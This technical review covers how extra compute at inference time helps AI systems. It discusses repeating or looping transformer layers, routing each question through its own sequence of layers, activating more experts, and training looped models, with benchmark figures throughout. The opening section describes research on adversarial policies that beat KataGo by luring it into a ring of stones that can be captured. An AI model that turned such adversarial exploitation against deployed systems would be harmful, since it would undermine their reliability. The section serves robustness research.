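*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a Go program that works much like AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any human. The researchers left KataGo unchanged and trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary learned to get KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo usually fails to defend such rings in time because its network misjudges their safety.

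The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, about 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in its first training games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the adversaries' win rates fall as KataGo searches more. But after KataGo's developer retrained the network on examples of the attack, a new version of the attack still won 65% of games at 4,096 simulations per move. After further retraining, another version won 56% at 65,536 simulations per move.

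The search formula suggests why extra simulations help so little. $Q$ is an average of the network's values, and averaging cancels errors when some values are too high and others too low. But if the same ring of stones appears in nearly every position the search reaches, nearly all of the values will be too high for the same reason. The search can correct them if it reaches the capture, but it may rarely try the relevant moves, because the same network rates how promising each move is.

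### How far the results apply outside games

A game-playing program contains the exact rules of the game, so it can compute every legal move and the position each one leads to. If the search reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the result and the evaluator isn't needed. Longer search therefore adds correct information that the evaluator lacked.

A language model that reasons for longer usually has no outside check on its steps. It writes and judges each step with the same weights, so the same error can affect both, much as KataGo's misjudgment affects both the values it assigns and the moves it chooses to examine. Formal mathematics is closer to chess, since a proof checker can reject an invalid step just as the rules reject an illegal move.

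Other systems are more likely to share the general shape of these returns than their size. Qwen3.5-9B's scores also rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of its reasoning. However, a score on a fixed set of problems can't exceed 100%, while an Elo rating can keep rising as long as there is a stronger opponent to beat.

Planning in the real world is less like chess, because a planner has to predict the consequences of each action. A model of a market or a battle that is slightly wrong about the first step may be badly wrong about the tenth, so the further ahead a program looks, the more often it evaluates situations that would never arise.

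## Can a finished language model gain from running layers twice or using more of its experts?

A chess program can search for longer, but a language model runs each layer only once per pass. Giving a finished model's layers more compute requires sending the hidden state through some of them again or using more experts per token than the model used in training.

### Repeating a block of layers

*LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes how to raise an open model's test scores with two gaming graphics cards and no training. Two surprising observations suggested the idea. First, language models from 2023 could read questions in Base64, a code that turns ordinary text into what looks like random characters, and reply correctly in the same code. Ng guessed that the early layers translate any input into a common internal form, the middle layers reason in that form, and the late layers translate back.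 Second, a hobbyist had built a model called Goliath-120b by alternating blocks of layers from two versions of Llama 2. At each join, the output of a later layer went into an earlier one, which never happens in training. The model still worked, though it was not a breakthrough.

Ng specifies a repeated block with two numbers, $i$ and $j$. The model runs layers 0 to $j-1$, then goes back to layer $i$ and runs from there to the end. With nine layers and the pair (2, 7), it runs layers 0 to 6 and then layers 2 to 8, so layers 2 to 6 run twice. Qwen2-72B, an older and larger relative of Qwen3.5-9B, has 80 layers and therefore 3,240 possible blocks. Ng tested them with two sets of short questions. The first was difficult arithmetic to be answered without any working, such as the cube root of 74,088,893,247, with partial credit for answers that were nearly right. The second came from EQ-Bench,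 in which the model rates how strongly the people in a social situation would feel certain emotions.

Repeating layers 45 to 51 worked best, and it adds about 9% to the layer calculations in each pass. Ng made this change to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and entered the modified model in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by average score on six benchmarks. It came first, and it beat the unmodified model on five of the six benchmarks. Ng lists gains of 17.7% on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and 8.2% on hard mathematics problems, and a loss of 2.1% on following instructions. These figures are consistent only if they are relative changes. The average rose by 2.6% to 44.75, or about 1.1 points, and the MuSR score by about 3.6 points.

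The leaderboard result is better evidence than the scores from the search, because Ng didn't use the six benchmarks to choose the block. But it comes from one model and has no standard errors. Other people later fine-tuned the modified model and reached still higher scores, but those scores include the effect of retraining.

Running some other blocks twice did obvious damage. A few of the modified models got stuck repeating themselves, and one proposed acting like cowboys and then produced pages of "hahaha".

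Ng proposes that a group of neighboring layers forms a circuit that carries out one complete operation. In this view, repeating the whole group can help because the model performs the operation again, while repeating a single layer is useless because it repeats only one step. In support, Ng reports that repeating a single layer of Qwen2-72B almost always lowered the scores. In a newer model, GLM-4.7, repeating a block that started at layer 35 improved arithmetic only if the block ended around layers 43 to 46.

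### Sixteen questions and thousands of candidates

Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, repeats the search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. The best single block, layers 24 to 34, raised the arithmetic score by 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the emotion score by 0.090. Ng then tried thousands of combinations of blocks, and the best raised the two scores by a total of 0.240.

But each set had only 16 questions, so Ng retested the 397 best candidates on 120 arithmetic questions and 139 emotion questions. The four choices that were best for their size gained between 0.018 and 0.028 in arithmetic. The block that had gained 0.120 was not among them. The highest total gain of any candidate was now 0.129, about half the figure from the search.

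Picking the best of many blocks could produce a drop like this by luck. Suppose that repeating a block changes the score on a typical question by 0.15, up or down at random, and that no block helps on average. The average over 16 questions would then typically be off by $0.15/\sqrt{16}$, or about 0.04. A model with 64 layers has 2,080 possible blocks. If their errors were independent, the luckiest block would show a gain of about 3.4 times the typical error, or 0.13. Its expected gain on fresh questions would be zero. The errors aren't independent, since many of the blocks overlap, so the gain from luck would be somewhat smaller.

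Luck probably doesn't fully explain the fall in arithmetic. The 16 questions were mostly cube roots, while half of the 120 were square roots, and a block might help more with one type than the other.

The emotion gains held up much better, with all four final choices gaining between 0.094 and 0.101. But one of the four repeats only layer 33, and the recipe theory doesn't easily explain why that would help. The result is also hard to reconcile with Ng's earlier test of single layers, in which repeating a layer never raised the score on the 16 emotion questions by more than 0.013. Either the small set was a poor guide, or Ng measured the starting scores differently in the two tests.

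The results in Panuganti's *CircuitProbe* (2026) are an even stronger reason to distrust small tests. Repeating three early layers of Mistral-7B raised its score on a short reasoning test from 29.4% to 70.6%, but duplicating layers lowered its score on a broader set of 250 questions from 52.8% to 47.2%. On the broader set, Panuganti found gains for four models with 3 billion weights or fewer and losses for two with about 7 billion. Ng had suspected the opposite, that larger models benefit more because their circuits are more separate. With 250 questions the standard error is up to about 3 points, so most of these changes could be chance. The exception is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, which rose from 16.4% to 26.4%.

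In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) duplicated only the attention step, not the feed-forward network that normally follows it. They report that duplicating it once or twice in the first layers often improved results considerably, both with and without further training. In Ng's scan of Qwen2-72B, duplicating the very first layers made results worse, but Ng duplicated whole layers, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

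### Why plain repetition usually fails

Training adapts each layer to the states it normally receives. After plain repetition of a block of layers, the next layer receives a state that the block has changed twice. In tests by Lys and colleagues, plain repetition of some blocks lowered Gemma 2's score on WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, nearly to the level of guessing.

Perhaps more surprisingly, some repetition does very little harm. Ng compared the hidden states of Qwen3.5-27B for four sentences: a fact and a line of poetry, each in English and Chinese. In most of the middle layers, the states for the same content in different languages were more alike than the states for different content in the same language. In the first few and last few layers, the states differed much more by language. Four sentences are a small sample, but the pattern fits Ng's guess about a common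 internal form. If a middle block takes in and puts out states of roughly the same kind, its output can pass through the block again without becoming nonsense.

*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how errors build up in a tiny network whose hidden state has only two numbers, so that it can be plotted. The network's error on new examples rose from 0.015 to 2.88 when the middle block ran twice, and to 335 when it ran eight times. In a language model, six plain passes through a block lowered average accuracy on 16 tests by 17.7 points.

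### Smaller steps instead of more steps

Chen and colleagues propose a way to repeat a block without moving the state so far. A block takes a state $x$ and returns $g(x) = x + F(x)$, where $F(x)$ is the change that the block makes. This is the formula for one step of Euler's method, a standard way of solving an equation for something that changes continuously:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x)$$

The method works out the rate of change at the start and assumes that it stays the same for the whole step. On this view, the block takes one large step from time 0 to time 1. Plain repetition takes another step of the same size and ends at time 2. Damped looping instead takes $K$ steps of size $1/K$ and still ends at time 1:

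$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}F(x_k)$$

For example, if the state is a single number, $x = 0$, and the block computes $F(x) = 0.5(4 - x)$, an ordinary pass adds $F(0) = 2$, so the next layer receives 2. Running the block again adds $F(2) = 1$, so the next layer receives 3. With two half-steps instead, the first adds half of $F(0)$, giving 1, and the second adds half of $F(1) = 1.5$, giving 1.75. The exact solution of $dx/dt = F(x)$ at time 1 is $4(1 - e^{-0.5})$, or about 1.57. The half-steps come closer to it than the ordinary pass because the second one recalculates $F$, which shrinks as $x$ approaches 4.

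This explains why damped looping does less harm than plain repetition, but not why it would help. In training, the later layers' weights adapted to an input of 2, not 1.57, so a more accurate solution of the equation isn't necessarily a better input for them. In Chen and colleagues' tiny network, two half-steps gave an error of 0.36, compared with 2.88 for plain repetition, but that was still 24 times the error of the ordinary pass.

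Two other findings suggest that staying near the ordinary result matters more than solving the equation accurately. Chen and colleagues' main recipe averages the result of the small steps with the ordinary result, and more sophisticated methods of solving the equation didn't reliably beat it. Lys and colleagues average the ordinary state with the repeated one and also report small gains, even though in the example this average is 2.5, further from 1.57 than the ordinary result.

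### How large the gains are

Lys and colleagues chose the block for each model on WinoGrande, then used the same block on five other benchmarks. With simple averaging, 12 of the 17 combinations of model and benchmark improved, one stayed the same and four got worse. Most changes were well under one point. Across all three averaging methods, the only gain larger than its standard error was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights rose from 25.0% to 26.4%, with a standard error of 1.2 points.

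The other gains may still be real. Both versions of a model answered the same questions, so chance affects the difference between their scores less than it affects either score. To tell, we would need to know how many questions went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. Lys and colleagues also tried adding random noise of the same size as the change from looping. This mostly lowered the scores slightly, so looping at least changes the state in a better way than random noise does.

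Chen and colleagues ran a much larger set of tests. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with 28 layers, they varied the number of middle layers in the loop and took two half-steps each time:

| Layers in the loop | Change in average accuracy on 16 tests (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.18 |
| 2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.21 |
| 4 | +0.55 |
| 6 | −0.82 |
| 12 | −0.63 |
| All 28 | −27.73 |

Looping four layers adds about 14% to the layer calculations. Looping all 28 uses the most compute, doubling those calculations, but performs by far the worst, even with damping. A half-step through the whole stack averages the state that enters the first layer with the state that leaves the last, and neither the first layer nor the output stage received anything like this mixture in training. A half-step through four middle layers mixes two states that are already similar.

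Chen and colleagues' largest gain was for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which rose by 2.64 points, from 57.1% to 59.8%, on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The exam has about 12,000 questions, so a gain of this size would be very unlikely to occur by chance if they had fixed the setting beforehand. They write that they used one recipe without tuning it for each test, but they also write that the table with this result reports the best loop configuration for each model family, so some of the gain may come from choosing among settings.

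In a cleaner check on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the layers to repeat were chosen before anything was scored. Accuracy rose on all eight benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. This is probably the best evidence that a finished model can gain from extra passes through its layers. The effect seems real, but it is small compared with the 16.5 points that Qwen3.5-9B gained when it reasoned for eight times as long.

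The result depends heavily on which layers are repeated. In most of Chen and colleagues' models the best block lay near the middle, as it did for Ng and for Lys and colleagues. Panuganti found it nearer the beginning, as did Eyal and colleagues. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) looped a seven-layer window at 17 positions in Qwen3-8B, and looping at some of them ruined the model.

### Choosing layers for each question

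Repeating the same block of layers for every question may not be best if different questions need different calculations. Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched for the best sequence of layers for each question separately. They used the same general kind of tree search as AlphaGo Zero, starting from the normal order and trying edits that skipped up to four layers or repeated a block of up to four. A sequence earned a reward of 1 if the model gave the right answer, minus a small penalty for length.

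With the search, the base version of Llama 3 with 3 billion weights went from 27.8% to 95.8% on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, but the search had access to the right answers. With four options per question, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time, so a search that tries many sequences will nearly always find one that happens to produce the right answer. All six models in the experiment reached exactly 95.8%, although their normal scores ranged from 24.8% to 76.0%, so the figure evidently reflects the search more than the models.

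The search also found large gains on mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is less likely. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights went from 10.0% to 84.2% on the easiest of five levels. These results show that some order of the same layers often leads to the right answer. But the search needs the right answer to identify that order, so it can't help a user who doesn't already know the answer.

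To make the idea usable, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, trained a small separate network to predict a good sequence from the question alone. It divides the layers into short segments and labels each one to skip, run once or run twice. The language model itself stays frozen, but the predictor is new software, so this is no longer a pure rewired run. The table compares the gains for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, in percentage points:

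| Difficulty of the mathematics problems | Search with access to the answer | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +47.3 | +3.5 |
| 2 | +43.5 | +1.7 |
| 3 | +42.4 | +2.8 |
| 4 | +34.8 | +2.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | +31.7 | +0.8 |

The comparison is rough because the model's normal score at the easiest level was 37.7% in one experiment and 51.1% in the other. Even so, the predictor captured only a small part of what the search had found.

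The gains did not always require more compute. With another model, which has 24 layers, the predictor's sequences averaged 23.3 layers on the easiest problems. The model ran 17% faster and still gained 5.7 points. In the search experiments, 34% of the questions that a model normally got wrong could be answered correctly with a shorter sequence. Some of the benefit therefore comes from skipping layers that do harm on a particular question rather than from adding compute.

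In *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such methods are. They made a multiple-choice test from ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Of the layer sequences that the search had accepted, two thirds failed when the answer options were in a different order.

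They also tested three trained systems for choosing layers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with seven language models. The normal pass averaged 66.0%. A predictor of Li and colleagues' type, retrained on examples from the exam, averaged the same because it had learned to leave the layers unchanged. The other two systems averaged 62.3% and 44.5%.

Štefánik and colleagues' method needs no training. For each subject, it takes ten questions with known answers and searches for the sequence of layers that gives those answers the highest probability. On new questions, the chosen sequence alone beat the normal pass on two of the seven models and did worse on five, by as much as 13 points. They then added a rule that uses the new sequence only when it raises the model's confidence in its answer by a set margin. With this rule, the average gain was 1.4 points, most of it from one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

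The same model did much better on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Its score rose from 27.1% to 42.9% with a sequence chosen using each puzzle's own examples, and to 54.0% with a vote among 15 sequences. This is the largest usable gain in any of these studies. However, DeepSeek trained this model to reason at length, and in the normal pass it had to answer immediately. Letting it reason first helped only slightly, and it never finished reasoning. The method lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 73.3% to 69.9%.

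Their analysis of the failures agrees with the usual explanation of why plain repetition does harm. They compared 419 pairs of sequences. Both sequences in a pair were run on the same problem and repeated the same number of layers, but only one led to the right answer. In 69% of the pairs, the sequence that led to the wrong answer left the state further from the states that the model's final stage normally receives. Most of the helpful sequences made a single extra pass through a short block. In the worked example above, each pass brings the state closer to 4, but in this model further passes pushed the state out in one main direction instead of letting it settle, and accuracy collapsed.

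Finished models may also be the hardest to improve in this way. Štefánik and colleagues studied OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. A quarter of the way through its main training, a vote among 15 sequences added 5.7 points. The gain disappeared after the developers trained the model to follow instructions. Better sequences still existed for many questions, but the model's confidence was now very high for nearly every answer, so it no longer helped to identify them.

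### Switching on more experts

Adding compute is simpler in a model with experts. A small component called the router scores all the experts in a layer for each token. The layer runs the $k$ experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Raising $k$ usually means changing one number, and it uses existing weights that would otherwise go unused for that token.

*Elastic MoE* (2025) reports that performance held when a model used slightly more experts than in training, then fell quickly as the number rose further. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) found a small gain before the fall, measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. One model, trained with up to four experts per token, had a perplexity of 12.61 with four, 12.36 with five, 12.63 with eight and 13.41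 with twelve. The fifth expert increased the experts' computation by 25% and improved perplexity by 2%.

Using more experts doesn't simply add more knowledge, partly because the extra experts are the ones that the router scored lower for the current token. They also dilute the others. In a design where the weights must add up to 1, if the two best experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a third joins with half the score of the second, the weights become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A sixth of the output then comes from an expert that the model would normally have left out.

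*Elastic MoE* attributes the drop in performance to combining experts that rarely or never ran together in training. Experts that do run together in training adapt to each other, much as successive layers do. Past the best number of experts, each additional one made the combinations less like those in training and lowered performance.

Developers can vary the number of experts during training so that the model can use more of them later through a setting change. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) started from a model that had always used one expert per layer and trained it on another 80 billion tokens. One version drew a new number between one and six for each batch of training text, so that a single model would learn to work at all six settings.

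Experts also complicate looping layers. When a block of layers with experts runs a second time, its routers receive slightly different states and may pick different experts. The second pass then performs a partly different calculation instead of refining the first, and the differences build up with each repeat. Chen and colleagues avoid this by repeating each layer before moving on to the next, instead of repeating the whole block. Each router chooses once, and the same experts run every time. For Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, looping the whole block lowered the score on a hard science exam by 2.0 points, while repeating layer by layer raised it by 0.9.

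The results for Qwen1.5-MoE, another model with experts, are less consistent. On OpenBookQA, a test of 500 science questions, looping the whole block raised the score by 1.0 point, while repeating layer by layer lowered it by 1.4. But Chen and colleagues report a gain of 1.6 points, or eight more correct answers, for the same model and test in their main results. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so all three results are compatible with no effect.

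## Is it worth training a model to use repeated layers?

Repeating a few layers of a finished model usually adds a point or less, because the later layers have adapted to states that went through those layers only once. If a model repeats layers during training instead, its weights can adapt to states that have gone through the same layers several times. This requires a training run and produces a new set of weights.

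### How a model learns to loop

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) describes Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion weights trained from scratch on about 800 billion tokens. It has eight layers. The first two turn the text into hidden states, the next four run repeatedly as a block with the same weights on each pass, and the last two turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 passes through the block, a token goes through $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers.

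The block starts from a random state $s_0$, and pass number $i$ computes

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$$

where $R$ is the block and $e$ is the output of the opening layers. Because $e$ comes in again on every pass, the state can settle on a result that depends on the text and not on the random start.

For each training step, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes at random, with an average of 32. Most draws were lower and a few were much higher, so the model had to make useful predictions after many different numbers of passes. Even so, their first two attempts failed. In one, the hidden states of all the tokens became the same. In the other, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous pass, and it predicted text no better with 32 passes than with one.

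A looped model also needs a rule for when to stop. Without extra training, Huginn can stop once another pass hardly changes its probabilities for the next token. With this rule, it took about 3.5 more passes on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a stopping rule into their Ouro models. After each pass $t$, a small component called the exit gate outputs a probability $\lambda_t$ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by pass $n$ is then

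$$1 - (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_n)$$

and the program stops once this exceeds a chosen threshold. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the running totals are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so a threshold of 0.8 stops the model after three passes. In a final stage of training, the gate learned to stop when another pass would no longer improve the prediction much. With an average of 2.5 passes, the model got about 66% on MMLU, compared with 67% when it always made four.

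### What the extra passes add

Huginn scored 57.2% on ARC-Easy, the school science questions, with 4 passes, 66.1% with 8, 68.4% with 16 and 69.9% with 32. Its score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose from 0% with one pass to 42.1% with 32.

The mathematics result overstates the benefit of looping, because a model trained for about 32 passes does badly with only one. The right baseline is a twin that Geiping and colleagues trained with the same eight layers and the same data, but which used the middle block only once. Looping still clearly helped. After 180 billion tokens, the twin got 46.4% on ARC-Easy, while Huginn got 53.6% with 32 passes and 34.0% with one. On GSM8K, the twin got 2.2% and Huginn, with 32 passes, got 10.2%.

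This comparison matches models by number of weights and doesn't account for how much calculation they do. With 32 passes, Huginn does about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights. OLMo-7B-0724, an ordinary open model with 7 billion weights, scored higher than Huginn on ARC-Easy (74.3%) and lower on GSM8K (28.9%). It used about a seventh of Huginn's calculation per token, but had trained on more than three times as much text.

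The useful number of passes depends on how much the prompt contains. On a harder set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt held only the question. With 25 to 50 worked examples in the prompt, it kept improving up to about 32 passes.

Zhu and colleagues trained the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The models repeat their whole stack of layers. Training began with eight passes through the stack but became unstable, so the researchers cut the number to four. They later tested the models with up to eight passes. The table gives MMLU scores for the basic models and OlympiadBench scores for versions with further training in written reasoning. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level science and mathematics problems.

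| Passes | MMLU, 1.4B | MMLU, 2.6B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 (number in later training) | 67.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the second pass, and scores usually fall beyond four passes. The fall is small on MMLU but severe for the larger model on OlympiadBench. This may be because an MMLU answer takes a single prediction, while a long chain of reasoning takes thousands, and small errors can add up.

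With four passes through its 1.4 billion weights, the smaller Ouro model scored about as well on many benchmarks as Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model with 4 billion weights. It therefore saves memory but not calculation, since its four passes require at least as much as one pass through 4 billion weights. The two models also trained on different text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of looping.

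Zhu and colleagues' small controlled experiments are more informative on that point. They trained looped and ordinary models to memorize biographies of invented people, and both stored about 2 bits of information per weight, so looping doesn't let a model of a given size store more facts. In another experiment, models had to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing any steps. On the longest expressions, an ordinary three-layer model got 11.0% right, and a three-layer model that looped four times got 92.2%. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does the same amount of calculation as the looped model, got 34.8%.

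Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, found a less favorable balance in larger models trained on ordinary text. One of their models has 12 layers and runs the middle four of them four times, so each token passes through 24. They compared it with ordinary models of 12 and 24 layers:

| Model | Simple reasoning tasks | Mathematics word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
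| 12 layers, no loop (equal parameters) | 35.4 | 5.4 | 17.3 |
| 12 layers, looped to 24 | 39.9 | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| 24 layers, no loop (equal FLOPs) | 34.6 | 13.6 | 18.6 |

Looping beat both ordinary models on the simple reasoning tasks, which include copying words and following chains of assignments such as $a = 3$, $c = a$. On word problems, adding 12 layers with their own weights helped far more than reusing four existing layers.

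### Computing an answer and keeping it

*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a looped model that has found the right answer keeps it if the loop continues. It used a task in which every intermediate result is known. The model received the rules of a small machine, such as "in state A, input 0 leads to state B", and a list of up to 32 inputs. It had to give the machine's final state and last output. The models were tiny, with a block of two layers, and learned to process one input per pass.

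Models trained to answer after 32 passes through the repeated layers got every problem right at pass 32, but only 61% of the same problems at pass 33 and 22% at pass 64. Training had not rewarded them for keeping the answer correct on later passes, so they learned to compute it without learning to preserve it.

A small change to the training target fixed this. Zhou and colleagues graded the result for one randomly chosen input instead of always grading the result for the last one. The result for the fifth input, for example, first appears on pass 5, but now it might still have to be correct on pass 32. Models trained this way kept 99.8% of their answers after 64 passes. Varying the number of passes in training also helped. Accuracy after 64 passes was 86% when the number of training passes had varied around an average of 36, and 30% when it had been fixed at 36.

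The rest of the calculation may not yet be able to use a result, even if it is correct and stays correct. In models that kept their answers well, Zhou and colleagues froze the hidden state for each input as soon as its result became correct, while the rest of the calculation continued. Accuracy on the final answer fell from 100% to between 4% and 6%. Freezing each state four passes later did no harm. A rule that stops the calculation separately for each token could therefore stop too early even when that token's prediction is right, because later tokens may depend on its unfinished state.

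These are small models on an artificial task, but the results suggest why Ouro gets worse after four passes. After Zhu and colleagues cut the number of passes from eight to four, Ouro was no longer trained to predict well after a fifth pass.

### Converting an existing model

Training from scratch is expensive, so several groups have tried to turn ordinary models into looped ones. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted three models with about 1 billion weights each. They discarded six of TinyLlama's 22 layers and kept four opening layers, eight to loop and four closing ones. They then trained the resulting model on about 50 billion tokens of mathematical text, gradually raising the average number of passes through the looped layers to save compute.

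A looped version trained with an average of four passes scored 38.0% on GSM8K when it used four. The original 22-layer model, after further training on the same text, scored 26.6%. The looped model stores fewer weights, but each token goes through 40 layers, so it does about 1.8 times as much calculation. With 32 passes, it does 12 times as much calculation as the original but scored about the same as with four, at 37.9%. The lack of a drop fits Zhou and colleagues' results, since the number of passes had varied in training.

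Training only on mathematics made the converted models slightly worse at other tasks. McLeish and colleagues got a better balance between mathematics and other tasks by training the model first on 26 billion tokens of general text, to help it recover from the removal of layers, and then on 26 billion tokens of mixed text. With 32 passes, that model scored 51.2% on GSM8K, compared with 45.2% for the original model after the same training, and the two scored about the same on MMLU.

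Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda (2025), in *Encode, Think, Decode*, instead trained models to repeat a small group of layers that seem to matter most for reasoning. For a model with 1 billion weights, this took another 50 billion tokens. McLeish and colleagues point out that the results leave out how much compute the models used, which makes it hard to judge whether the benefit justifies the extra compute. A third conversion, *Closing the Loop* (2026), used 60 to 84 billion tokens on a model with 1.7 billion weights. The looped model performed better than the same model given identical training without the loop, but worse than a larger model.

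A narrow skill may need much less training. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, froze a model's half a billion weights and trained only 6 million new ones on a single task. The model learned to carry out one step of the task per pass. It also worked on problems about 1.5 times as deep as those in its step-by-step training, with 70% accuracy up to 18 steps.

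### Two tests for a cheap loop

Rhea Sukthanker and Pashmina Cameron of Microsoft, in *There Is No Free Loop*, asked whether a much shorter training run would be enough. If a model has $N$ layers and the loop runs $m$ of them a second time, each token costs about

$$c = \frac{N + m}{N}$$

times as much. Repeating eight of 32 layers gives 40/32, or 1.25. The user pays this for every token the model ever reads or writes, so the gain has to be worth more than anything else the same compute could buy.

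The looped model has to pass two tests. In the equal-parameter comparison, it has to beat a twin without the loop, trained on the same batches of text in the same order and for the same number of steps. This controls for the benefit of the training itself. In the equal-FLOPs comparison, it has to beat the best unlooped run that uses no more compute, which might be the twin trained on more tokens.

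Most of their looped models were versions of Qwen3.5 trained to use the loop and write out their reasoning at the same time. The short training run used 100 million tokens and the long one 400 to 464 million, about a hundredth of what the successful conversions used. Scores for the short run are averages over GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Averages for the long run also include two sets of problems from AIME, a demanding American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

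| Model and training | Twin | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, short | 44.2% | 48.3% |
| 4B, short | 82.7% | 82.3% |
| 9B, short | 86.5% | 85.9% |
| 4B, long | 59.7% | 59.7% |
| 9B, long | 67.6% | 66.3% |

Only the smallest model, at 0.8B, gained, and it did so in all four of its training runs. None of the changes at 4B and 9B in the table is statistically significant. The 0.8B model also passed the equal-FLOPs test, scoring 48.0% against 45.1% for the best unlooped run that used no more compute. Two further recipes didn't help the larger models. After reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the looped models did no better than their unlooped twins. A recipe designed to teach the 4B model to use its second pass lowered its score from 60.3% to 51.0% when applied after the reasoning training.

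A ceiling on the scores can't explain these results. The 4B twin solved fewer than half of the AIME and GPQA-Diamond problems, and the 9B twin did 6 to 13 points better on them. Sukthanker and Cameron also estimated how much a loop should add if it were as good a use of compute as a larger model. The 9B model has 2.25 times as many weights as the 4B model and scored 7.9 points higher on average, while the loop multiplied the cost by 1.29. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of compute, the loop should be worth about 2.5 points:

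$$7.9 \times \frac{\ln 1.29}{\ln 2.25} \approx 7.9 \times 0.314 \approx 2.5$$

The measured effect was 0.0 ± 1.1 points. There was no gain of the required size, though the benchmarks could have detected one.

It is unclear why the small model benefits and the larger ones don't, but the amount of training may matter as well as size. When Sukthanker and Cameron trained the 0.8B and 4B models on up to 5.2 billion tokens of ordinary text, both looped models began to predict text better than their unlooped twins after about 0.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion, the 0.8B twin would have needed 1.18 times as much text to match the looped model, and that ratio was still rising. This is close to the extra compute needed to train the loop, which is 1.16 to 1.25 times as much, depending on how one counts. The failures at 4B and 9B are therefore good evidence that brief loop training doesn't help larger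 models, but they don't rule out a benefit from longer training.

### A free rule that does some of the same work

Part of the small model's gain came from finishing more of its answers. The 0.8B twin finished only 72% of its answers on GSM8K and 44% on MATH-500, because its reasoning often repeated itself until the token budget ran out. The looped model finished slightly more on GSM8K.

A simple rule called budget forcing fixes many of these cases. It is the reverse of the "Wait" trick: when only 512 tokens of the budget remain, the program ends the reasoning and the model has to write an answer. The rule adds no compute per token, and it helped the twin more than the loop did. These are the average scores for two of the training runs:

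| 0.8B model | Plain | With budget forcing | With budget forcing and three times the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 43.9% | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| Looped | 48.2% | 56.5% | 64.1% |

With the rule on both models, looping added 2.3 points, all on GSM8K. With the rule on neither, looping would seem to add 4.3 points, some of which the rule could have supplied without looping. With the rule on the twin alone, looping would seem harmful. The 2.3-point gain is somewhat fragile. In a check on one training run, it was no longer clear at the normal token budget when the program reserved 1,024 tokens for the answer instead of 512. But looping did more than help the model finish, because on GSM8K problems that both plain models finished, the looped model was right 79.1% of the time and the twin 75.6%.

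### Loops without training, at equal cost

Sukthanker and Cameron ran the same tests on Qwen3-8B with damped looping added and no further training. With 1.25 times the compute, its score rose from 89.4% to 91.4% on GSM8K and from 76.0% to 76.6% on MATH-500. Neither rise is statistically significant. Qwen3-14B, which took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model, scored 80.2% on MATH-500.

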